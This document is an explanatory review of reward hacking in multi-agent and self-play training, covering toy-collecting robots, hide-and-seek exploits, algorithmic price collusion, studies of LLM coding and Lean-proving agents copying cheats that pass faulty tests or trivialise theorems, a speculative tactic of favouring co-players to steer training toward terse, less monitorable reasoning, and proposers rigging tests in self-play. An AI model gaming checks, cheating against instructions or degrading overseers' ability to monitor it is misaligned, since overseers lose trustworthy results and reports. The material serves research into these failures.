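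A robot that works as intended collects all 20 toys in the hour and earns 20 points. It could instead earn 58 points by finding one toy, then dropping it and picking it up again for the remaining 57 minutes, which would leave 19 toys on the floor. The designer adds a rule that a robot earns nothing for picking up a toy that it dropped itself. A lone robot then only loses time by dropping toys, so its best policy is to clear the room.

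She then buys a second robot and applies the same rule to both. Each robot finds a toy. After that, once a minute, both drop their toys and each picks up the one the other just dropped. Neither picks up a toy it dropped itself, so every pickup counts.

| Highest-paid behaviour | Points per robot | Toys off the floor |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, no patch | 58 | 1 |
| One robot, with the patch | 20 | 20 |
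| Two robots, no patch | 58 | 2 |
| Two robots, with the patch | 58 | 2 |

Two honest robots would clear the room in half an hour and earn only 10 points each.

The two definitions of hackability give different results for the second row. A lone robot that picks up ten toys and drops five earns 10 points and leaves five in its basket. One that picks up seven and keeps them earns 7 points. The patched reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so it is still hackable by the strict definition. But the highest-reward policy clears the room, so the patched reward is not hackable by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. With two robots, the highest-reward behaviour leaves the room in a mess.

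Neither robot has to plan this or send a message. If both run copies of one policy, as in self-play, any update that makes one robot drop toys more often does the same to the other, so each finds more toys to pick up. A shared team reward would make the habit even easier to learn, because a robot that drops a toy would be rewarded as soon as its partner picks it up. If the robots learn separately from individual rewards, a robot gains from dropping a toy only when its partner drops one in return, so the habit might never start.

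A better fix is to subtract a point from a robot whenever a toy leaves its basket. A robot then gains one point and loses one in each exchange, and its total for the hour equals the number of toys in its basket at the end. This reward is potential-based, with the number of toys held as the potential and no discounting. It works for any number of robots because the total depends on where the toys end up, whereas the first patch only blocked one robot's trick.

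Testing each robot alone would have found no faults. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more generally that a group may lack the safety properties of its members.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a wider account of such failures. It starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it, and lists five ways in which several agents can make this problem worse. Agents may jointly push a system past the point where the measure still tracks the goal, or get in each other's way despite having compatible goals. One agent may also exploit gaps in another's model of the world, feed it false or filtered data, or take over the system it runs on.

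In one of his models, each agent $i$ raises its own measure $x_i$, and everyone's goal depends on the sum:

$$G=\begin{cases}a+\sum_i x_i & \text{if }\sum_i x_i\le T\\[2pt] a-\sum_i x_i & \text{if }\sum_i x_i>T\end{cases}$$

With $a=0$, a threshold $T=10$ and three agents at 3 each, $G=9$. If one agent moves up to 4, the sum is 10, which does not exceed the threshold. If all three do, the sum is 12 and $G$ drops to −12, although every agent's own measure has improved. Manheim gives the example of fishing fleets in separate regions, each of which sees only its own catch until the whole fish population collapses.

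The robots do not fit Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure, in which an agent harms its own outcome because of what others do, since each robot earns 58 points instead of 10. He also says that his list leaves out agents that manipulate a system through coordinated action. The robots do fit the "nearest unblocked strategy", an idea he takes from earlier work, in which an optimiser forbidden from using one trick moves to the closest one still allowed. Manheim describes this as a result of more optimisation power, but here the robots were no more capable than before and the change was that there were two of them.

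### Can a win-or-loss reward be hacked?

Pickups and captures are stand-ins, and it is tempting to think that a plain reward for winning leaves nothing to hack. The argument runs as follows:

1. The designer wants the agent to win and cares about nothing else.
2. The agent earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no other rewards.
3. The program that decides who has won applies the rules that the designer has in mind.
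4. The proxy and the true objective therefore rank all policies identically, so no change of policy can raise one and lower the other.

The conclusion follows from the definition of hackability, so whether it holds depends on the premises. These have separate support, because in a zero-sum game the side that a loophole hurts has a reason to learn how to close it.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used self-play to train teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. The agents received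 no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to climb in using ramps, and the hiders took 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies to emerge, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a loose box and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too.

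Premise 2 was already slightly false. The designers had added a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square, to keep behaviour within what they call a reasonable space. So the reward for being hidden or seen was evidently not enough to keep the agents playing the intended game.

Whether premise 3 holds for box surfing depends on what the objective was. If it was to find hiders under the simulator's rules, the seekers achieved it, and Baker and colleagues present box surfing as the fifth of six stages of increasingly skilled play. If the objective was hide-and-seek as people play it, the seekers were playing a different game, since nobody can propel a crate while standing on it. The project's longer-term hope was that such training would produce skills useful in the physical world, and by that standard the 380 million episodes led to a hack. OpenAI's announcement describes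 a cruder example, in which hiders exploited the way the physics engine handles contact to remove the ramps from the play area. An attack on Go programs raises the same doubt about premise 3 because it relied on the scoring rules.

The opposing side did respond, as the second argument predicts. Hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter. Their reward still kept falling, which Baker and colleagues say is probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. The hiders adapted to the loophole but didn't remove it, so both sides went on training in the same unrealistic physics. Competition also doesn't protect against a loophole that benefits both sides equally, because neither gains by closing it.

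A win-or-loss reward removes the faults of shaped rewards, but it cannot correct a simulator or rulebook that differs from the game the designer cares about.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Competing agents can also benefit their owners while harming everyone else. Manheim mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that set their prices based on each other's and raised the price of a biology textbook to tens of millions of dollars. If one seller always charges 1.3 times its rival's price and the other charges 0.99 times, prices rise by about 29% each round, and a 50-dollar book passes a million dollars within 40 rounds. The Amazon case, however, harmed only the sellers, who presumably sold no books.

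In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. Each program's reward was its own firm's profit, and it could see the prices from the previous round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. With two firms, they usually settled on prices that earned the firms about 70 to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition.

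The programs kept prices high because they had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to the high level. In the paper's standard market, each firm makes about 0.22 per round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the cartel price. A firm that undercuts the cartel price as profitably as possible makes about 0.41, but only for one round. If the rival responds with five rounds at the competitive price, the undercutting firm makes about 1.5 over the six rounds. It would have made about 2.0 by leaving its price alone, so keeping the price high is the best response. The two robots keep exchanging toys for the same reason, since a robot that stopped dropping them would soon have none to pick up.

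For the owner this is not reward hacking, because the owner wanted profit and got it. Customers pay the higher prices, but the reward never included their interests. A regulator who relies on competition to keep prices low has a stronger case that the system has failed. The harm is the same whether or not this counts as reward hacking, but the remedy differs, because measuring the firms' profit more accurately would not lower prices.

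The evidence comes from a simulated market with stable demand, where the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. They also earned a smaller share of the extra profit as firms joined, 64% with three firms and 56% with four. A new rival would be a distribution shift, and the collusion may or may not survive it.

The public may also lose when agents compete too hard, not only when they stop competing, as with prices. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, give the example of marketing agents that post misleading content to compete for attention on social media. They look to enforced norms, like those in human societies, for a remedy.

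### Cheating that spreads between language models

Language-model agents increasingly read and reuse each other's work, so a trick that one agent finds can spread to the rest. Two studies from late 2026 examine this in groups of already trained models, where the "reward" is only a program marking their work as passed. Neither study trains the agents jointly, so the results show how cheating spreads in use but not how joint training would affect it.

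*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could write correct code and fail that test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer, although the instructions explicitly forbade this.

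Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that did not read it.

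Seeing a colleague get away with it had a larger effect. Vaid planted between zero and three accepted cheats in the record and measured how many agents then cheated themselves:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

An accepted cheat could raise cheating by acting as permission or by showing a method that works, and the experiments support both explanations. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating even though it contained no method. Adding a line about an audit reversing the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was the same. The method also seems to matter, because 68% is still high for a cheat that the record described as penalised, and a working cheat shown to lone agents as an anonymous snippet raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12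 in 60.

Vaid also concludes that rejecting a cheat does little to stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. That 34% is hard to interpret, because in two other experiments 32% and 44% of agents running the same model cheated without seeing another agent cheat. The audit experiment is better evidence, since it compares the same cheat under different labels.

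Warnings worked if they came early. When an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 20% if the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% if the record already marked it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In networks without warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Whether cheating spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

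The headline figure of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked, and 16,129 of these ran a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may not hold in other settings.

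A second preregistered experiment, reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), found a much weaker influence. It used 420 teams of three agents across seven models, also on coding tasks with one contradictory test. A scripted teammate either said in the chat that it had cheated and that everyone does, said that it had reported the problem honestly, or never posted. The cheating rate was 62.9% with the silent teammate, 66.2% after the confession and 55.7% after the honest message, so the honest message changed the rate more than the confession did.

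Differences between the settings could explain the gap. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, each agent had a different task, so it heard about a cheat but saw no code it could reuse, and no system had marked the cheat as accepted. Their agents were also under pressure, having read that three earlier attempts had failed, and most of them cheated anyway. Some models had little room to change in either direction. The two studies suggest that working code marked as accepted spreads cheating far more than a colleague's bad attitude does.

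In Google DeepMind's study, a first cheat arose by itself. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems and could use a message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The instructions required genuine proofs. Once the system accepted a proof, it closed that problem to all other agents.

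The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a problem to make the statement trivial to prove. The checker accepted the result, and the system copied it into the library, where all the agents could read it. Within about 27 minutes the trick had spread and the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. About 9% of the agents exploited the flaw from the start and another 5% began to exploit it after first working honestly, while 62% never noticed it.

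The remaining 24% objected. Without being told to, they tested suspicious proofs, warned others, filed bug reports and suggested better checks, and at least two stopped work in protest. But they couldn't remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and no one was monitoring the bug reports in real time. Vaid's result about timing suggests that they also failed because their warnings came after the system had accepted the cheat.

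Agents used the same channels to share the trick and to complain. According to The Indian Express, the researchers argue that cutting off legitimate channels would push agents towards hidden ones, and that developers should provide channels that people can monitor. The evidence comes from one swarm on one set of problems, which is weak support for a general policy. The race to finish first may also have mattered, because an agent working honestly could lose its problem to a false proof at any moment.

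### Choosing whom to help

If agents like these did learn together, they might affect training as well as the current task. Khoriaty and Riché (2026), in *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, suggest that an agent could steer training by choosing which co-players to help. Those co-players would succeed more often, and training would reinforce whatever they were doing at the time. Khoriaty and Riché call the idea "conceptual and speculative" and do not claim that anyone has observed it in training.

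Suppose half of an agent's partners write out their reasoning in full and half keep it terse, with no effect on how well they work. A partner succeeds 70% of the time with the agent's help and 30% without it. If the agent helps only the terse partners, terse attempts succeed 40 percentage points more often, so training makes terse reasoning more common even though nobody rewarded terseness itself. People who rely on that reasoning to monitor the models would then have less to read.

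If the agent earns reward only for its own task, letting some partners fail doesn't reduce its reward, so training doesn't discourage the favouritism. Under a shared team reward, the favouritism does reduce the agent's reward, because the team succeeds 50% of the time instead of a possible 70%. Khoriaty and Riché likewise say that the training pressure against this behaviour depends on how the designer sets up the rewards. They add that the behaviour could also arise by accident, if agents break out of their isolation during training and begin to interact.

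The conjecture requires an agent that has a lasting preference about how other agents behave, can recognise that behaviour, and acts on that preference consistently over many episodes. This would be difficult to detect even if it happened, because an agent with no such preference that works better with partners whose style resembles its own would leave the same pattern in the training data.

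## Language models that set their own training problems

A board game comes with its own task, but a language model that trains on mathematics or programming needs a steady supply of problems, and people write them slowly. In the proposer-solver loop, the model both writes and solves the problems, so they can get harder as it improves. The solver's reward is fairly easy to define because a program can check whether an answer is correct, but the proposer's is harder because no similar check exists for whether a problem was worth solving.

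### One round of Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues built in 2025, started from a single program that returns its input. Suppose that later in training the proposer writes a function that sorts a list of numbers, drops the largest and adds the rest. The proposer also supplies an input, the list 4, 1, 9. Python runs the function and gets 5. The system also checks that the program doesn't use any packages on a list of those that could damage the machine, and that it gives the same output on a second run. A program that returns a random number would normally fail the second check.

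The system can turn material like this into three kinds of problem:

- In deduction, the kind described earlier, the solver has to predict the 5.
- In abduction, the solver sees the function and the 5 and has to find a list that produces it. Any such list counts, so 2, 3, 7 is also correct.
- In induction, the proposer supplies several inputs and a short description. The solver sees half of the input-output pairs and writes a program, which Python tests on the other half, so memorising the visible pairs does not help.

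If the solver gets two of eight attempts at the deduction problem right, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The solver receives −0.5 for each wrong answer, or −1 if it is badly formatted. The problem goes into a store regardless of the proposer's reward. In later rounds, the proposer's prompt includes examples from this store and an instruction to write something different.

The method raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although the model had trained only on programming puzzles. Little of the improvement came from rewarding the proposer. In a separate comparison on the general-purpose version of the model, which started at 39.8%, the full method reached 46.8%, compared with 45.4% when only the solver role was trained.

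### What "1 minus the solve rate" pays

Absolute Zero's exception for problems that the solver never solves matters, because the simpler formula without it pays the maximum for them:

| Solve rate | 1 minus solve rate | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the simpler formula, the proposer can earn the maximum reward by posing a false theorem or a garbled question. Absolute Zero prevents this, but its reward still depends only on how often the solver fails, not why.

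Suppose the solver is learning algebra. One problem needs a substitution that the solver has nearly mastered, and another consists of three easy sums hidden in a page of irrelevant conditions. If the solver gets each right one time in five, both earn the proposer a reward of 0.8. Practice on the substitution problem will be useful elsewhere, while practice on the padded one mostly teaches the solver to read padding. Once the solver manages the substitution half the time, the proposer can hack its reward by switching to padded sums, which raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.8 even though the solver learns less. Padding is also easier to produce than a new idea, and it works on any subject.

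### Theorems with too many ors

Bailey and colleagues looked for this effect in a much longer run than earlier projects had attempted. They fixed a list of 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, and tried to get a model to prove as many as possible in the proof-checking language Lean. They built the list from a large public collection by removing theorems that existing provers could easily prove and ones that looked false.

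Solver, Conjecturer (the proposer) and Guide (the role that grades the problems) all began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every theorem on the list. For each theorem that it had never proved, the Conjecturer wrote one related but simpler theorem, and the solver made eight attempts at that too. The Conjecturer's reward was a product:

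$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is 1 minus the solve rate, except that it is zero for theorems that the solver never proved and for the easiest 30% in the round. For $R_{\text{guide}}$, the Guide grades the new theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant premises (1 if so, 0 if not):

$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\bigr)$$

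If the complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero regardless of the other grades. A theorem that concludes "A or B or C", with three unrelated parts, gets nothing however hard it is to prove. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises scores $4+1+1=6$. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the theorem's reward is $0.75\times6=4.5$, which the system then rescales against the other theorems in the round.

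Bailey and colleagues then removed the Guide and left everything else the same. After about 4 million outputs, the Conjecturer's theorems began to deteriorate. The share with an either-or conclusion rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% among the theorems on the list, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

An either-or conclusion could earn a high reward. To prove "A or B or C or D or E", the solver needs to prove only one part. Suppose only one of the five is provable, and the solver picks one at random to work on. It succeeds a fifth of the time, and the Conjecturer earns 0.8. But the solver is practising guessing, which has little to do with the target theorem. Consistent with this, the solver in the run without the Guide had more solvable theorems to train on but proved fewer of the theorems on the list.

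To compare methods over the long run, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved so far and extrapolated it to its limit. The full method's limit was 67.1%, about 7 points higher than the limit for their best ordinary reinforcement learning method, which used no generated theorems. The version without the Guide had a limit of 65.5%, so most of that gain did not come from the Guide. The 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the 1.1 points by which the limit varied when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The run with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, which is stronger evidence that the Guide helps.

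Showing the Conjecturer an unproved theorem to work towards mattered more. Without either a target or the Guide, it still wrote difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the list than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times its size. The large model was scored by pass@4, which counts a theorem as proved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. The small model made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem over some 200 rounds, and it trained on those same theorems throughout. Self-play therefore got a great deal out of a small model on a fixed list, but the small model is not necessarily better at mathematics than the large one. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. Self-play proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that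 ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, although it had up to twice as many outputs.

The solver can also cause the loop to stall. When trained with CISPO, a popular training algorithm for language models, the solver soon gave almost the same answer at every attempt. It therefore proved most theorems either every time or never, and the Conjecturer earned no reward in either case. With no differences in reward to learn from, the Conjecturer stopped improving, and the final result was about the same as training without generated theorems.

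### Could the proposer fool the Guide?

The Guide's score is a proxy too, so in principle the Conjecturer could learn to write theorems that the Guide overrates. The Guide was a frozen copy of a fairly small model, so it could not adapt if that happened.

The evidence that the Conjecturer did not exploit the Guide is limited. Bailey and colleagues wrote the grading rules after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems, noted their faults and instructed the Guide to penalize them. The rules explicitly give zero to sprawling either-or conclusions. Such conclusions stayed rare, which shows that the Conjecturer didn't get around that rule, but it could have found other ways to exploit the Guide. For example, it might write short, tidy theorems that use the target's vocabulary but don't help prove it. The Guide's average score stayed high throughout training, but it would also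 have stayed high if the Conjecturer were exploiting the Guide.

Progress on the original list is better evidence, since the Lean checker measures it without the Guide. The solver kept proving new theorems, so any fooling of the Guide was not bad enough to stop progress. Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone changes as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on labels that record whether each generated theorem was soon followed by a proof of its target. These labels would be noisy, since the solver may prove a target for unrelated reasons.

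*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure a problem's usefulness more directly. Training on a problem moves the model's internal weights in some direction, called the gradient. The method compares the gradient $g$ of a new problem with the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ of reference problems that represent what the designer wants the model to learn:

$$r=\frac{\langle g,\,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

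The reward is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A problem is eligible only if the solver sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. In programming self-play, the references were 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Over three runs, models trained with this reward averaged 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than models trained with Absolute Zero's reward.

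The same reward failed in Lean, on the list of 3,323 theorems. The reference was the solver's earlier proof of a theorem, and the proposer saw that theorem in its instructions. The proposer could therefore match the theorem's gradient most reliably by copying the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of the one in the instructions, and many differed only in their variable names. With a solve-rate reward, fewer than 1% were near-copies after the 40th round.

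*CompassPlay*'s remedy multiplies a theorem's reward by the share of its wording that is new, so a theorem that overlaps 90% with its original keeps a tenth of its reward. In one run of each, the corrected version matched the solve-rate reward's results with 40% less computing time. The overlap counts shared symbols and words, so a proposer could presumably still get some credit for a copy by renaming enough of it.

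Other designs score the structure of a problem. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) does this for optimisation problems, multiplying scores for validity, correctness and informative structure to get the proposer's reward. It reports better results with this reward than with one based on the solve rate.

### Filtering the problems instead

These remedies all change the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the filter deciding which problems enter training matters more than the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write Python programs and predict their output, and varied three things.

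One was the filter, which let a problem into training only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any problem in a readable format entered training.

They also varied the solver's reward. Some solvers earned 1 for matching the program's real output. For the others, each answer earned the share of the solver's 16 answers to that problem that matched it. If twelve answers are "7" and four are "9", each "7" earns 0.75 and each "9" earns 0.25, regardless of which is correct.

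The proposer always earned 1 minus the solve rate. In some runs the system calculated that rate from the program's real output, and in others from the output the proposer claimed the program would give.

To find out whether any effect was peculiar to Python, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small artificial language. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, and a valid program always returns exactly one whole number. The accuracies on test problems were:

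| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | real output | real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | agreement | real output | 67% | 63% |
| On | agreement | claimed output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | real output | real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | real output | claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | agreement | real output | 0.2% | 38% |
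| Off | agreement | claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every model trained with the filter improved several-fold, including those whose solver was never given a correct answer, while every model trained without it ended close to zero.

The models without a filter failed in two ways. Those trained on agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues tracked the agreement reward minus the share of answers that were correct. In the unfiltered Python runs, this gap rose to about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the 16 answers were nearly always identical and nearly always wrong. With the filter, the gap stayed small, probably because correct attempts at a problem with one definite answer match while wrong ones vary, so the most common answer is often right.

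The solvers that trained on real outputs failed because many unfiltered problems had no stable answer. For instance, a Python program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order each time it runs. The solvers could not predict such outputs, so their rewards were mostly noise.

#### Faster collapse with better problems

In Python, an unfiltered agreement solver collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward depended on real outputs than when it did not. Pu and colleagues call this unexpected result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that such a proposer writes cleaner, better-structured problems, on which the solver can more quickly learn to give the same answer every time. The agreement reward rises fastest on these problems, and it does not favour the correct answer over any other.

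Results in the small language give this finding little support. There, the agreement solver finished at 38% with the proposer that had access to the real outputs and at 18% with the other, so this access seems to have limited the damage. The paradox concerns how fast the models collapsed in Python, where both ended near zero. The explanation is plausible but untested.

#### A leaky filter

Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the bad problems past the filter in runs where the solver trained on agreement and the proposer on its own claimed outputs. At a leak rate of 5%, each problem the filter should have rejected had a 5% chance of entering training.

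Accuracy on Python output prediction was 67.4% with no leak, 66.8% with a 5% leak, 65.1% with a 20% leak and 0.4% with a 40% leak. Although the 5% leak barely changed accuracy, it raised the gap between agreement and correctness on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44.

The test score showed almost no problem until the model had collapsed. An average over several kinds of test was even less useful as a warning. At the 40% leak, this average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, even though the model could no longer do the task it was training on. The gap on the training problems was the earliest warning, but measuring it requires correct answers, and designers train on agreement mainly because they don't have those answers.

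In another run, the filter was perfect for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a model with no leak. Pu and colleagues conclude that loosening the filter doesn't help even a model that has already stabilised. The size of the drop is odd because a 5% leak from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the drop.

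#### How far the claim goes

Pu and colleagues conclude that the stability of self-play depends on the filter, not the reward. But when they removed the filter in their own small language, the reward determined which models collapsed. Solvers trained on real outputs stayed near their starting level of 53% (at 50% and 58%), while solvers trained on agreement fell well below it. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a filter, because its programs always have one definite output. That is reasonable, but it narrows their claim to the need for problems with definite answers, which an explicit filter is one way to get.

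The improvements in the small language are also slight. On the 150-problem test, one filtered run scored 60% and one unfiltered run scored 58%, a difference of three problems.

The rewards were also more alike than the phrase "every reward variant" suggests. All of them gave the proposer 1 minus the solve rate, with no exception for problems that the solver never solves, so a program with an unpredictable output would earn close to the maximum reward. The experiment did not test whether Absolute Zero's exception alone would have slowed the collapse. It also had nothing like the Guide.

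Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that filtering out wrong answers is not enough to produce useful problems. Lean checks every proof exactly, so their solver never trained on a wrong answer, but without the Guide the Conjecturer still drifted into either-or theorems. The two groups use "collapse" for different things. In the unfiltered Python runs, the solver lost an ability it had started with. In the Lean run without the Guide, the solver kept improving, but more slowly, because the problems got worse. A strict filter prevents the loss of ability, but it doesn't separate problems that help the solver progress from theorems that only string clauses together.

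### A problem-setter with too much freedom

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) go further in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, arguing that a clever enough proposer can always win at the solver's expense. Their system, which Meta researchers first released in December 2025, trains on real software. As proposer, the model gets a code repository, breaks something in it, and deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it sees the missing tests and has to repair the code. Before the solver starts, the system checks, among other things, that the bug makes enough tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it.

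A bug that fails these checks earns the injecting role −1. A valid bug that the solver always or never fixes earns −0.8. For any other solve rate $s$, the reward is $1-1.8s$, so a bug the solver fixes one time in five earns 0.64 and one it fixes half the time earns 0.1.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It consistently scored higher than the same model trained on problem descriptions and tests from people.

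#### The best solve rate to aim for

The argument about the proposer, in an appendix to the same paper, starts from the fact that the system estimates the solve rate from only a few attempts. A proposer that aims for extremely hard problems will often see all the attempts fail. With Absolute Zero's reward and eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right with probability $p$ earns on average

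$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

The second term removes the reward when all eight attempts fail. The average is 0.29 at $p=0.05$ and 0.50 at $p=0.5$, and it peaks at 0.65 when $p$ is about 0.26. The bug reward is the same expression stretched and shifted, so it peaks at the same $p$, which Wei and colleagues give as around 0.2. The proposer gets the highest average reward when the solver succeeds on about one attempt in four, regardless of how the proposer achieves that rate.

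A proposer that controls enough of the problem can fix that rate itself:

1. It writes a test that ignores the repair and passes at random a quarter of the time. Whatever the solver does, it succeeds a quarter of the time.
2. The designer bans random tests. The proposer now computes a number from the text of the solver's code and passes the repair if the number falls in the lowest quarter. The same code always gets the same result, so the test is no longer random, but different repairs still pass about a quarter of the time. An exception for the original code lets the test pass the validity checks.
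3. The designer takes the tests out of the proposer's hands. The proposer hides the same trick in the program itself and scrambles the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver cannot find it.

In every case the proposer gets its maximum reward, while the solver's successes don't depend on how well it repairs code. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does. They concede in a footnote that the term is not strictly accurate in the last case, because the solver could still lower the success rate by breaking more of the code. The solver has no reason to do so, because it would only lose reward.

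The trick in step 2 would pass a filter like the one Pu and colleagues recommend, because the program gives the same output every time it runs. It could even work in Absolute Zero's abduction problems. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles its input with some tedious arithmetic and returns the remainder after division by 4. The solver has to find an input for which the answer is 3. If it can't follow the arithmetic, it has to guess, and will be right a quarter of the time.

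A solver that learned to do the arithmetic would beat that program, but then the proposer could make the arithmetic longer. Wei and colleagues call this a tunnel-vision strategy, in which the proposer varies one kind of difficulty and neglects everything else the solver should learn. The proposer needs much less freedom to do this than to rig the tests. For example, it can chain problems together so that the solver must get all of them right. If the solver gets each link right half the time, it solves a chain of two 25% of the time. When its success rate per link rises to 70%, the proposer needs four links (24%), and at 90% it needs thirteen (25%). The proposer's reward stays near its maximum while the solver practises one narrow skill.

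These are thought experiments. Wei and colleagues do not report that their model did any of this, and they note that even a very capable model might not find such strategies if it isn't aware of its situation. When they simply asked the model for bugs, it produced easy ones, mostly one-line changes such as turning a 0 into a 1, which taught the solver little. The either-or theorems are the closest observed case, and they came from ordinary training pressure without any apparent plan.

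In Go, more self-play brings both players closer to perfect play, which is what the designer wants. If Wei and colleagues are right, perfect play by a problem-setter is useless, so the designer should stop well short of it. They recommend basing problems on large and varied real material, such as existing code, and keeping the problem-setter close to its original instructions.

#### Whether to reward the proposer at all

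A simpler precaution is to drop the solve rate from the proposer's reward. Wei and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, and the solver ended up almost as good. They suspect that a single noisy number contains too little information about what made a bug hard. Two other results also suggest that dropping the solve rate loses little. Training the proposer added only 1.4 points in Absolute Zero, and a run in *CompassPlay* that trained only the solver averaged 48.0% on mathematics, against 47.7% with Absolute Zero's reward.

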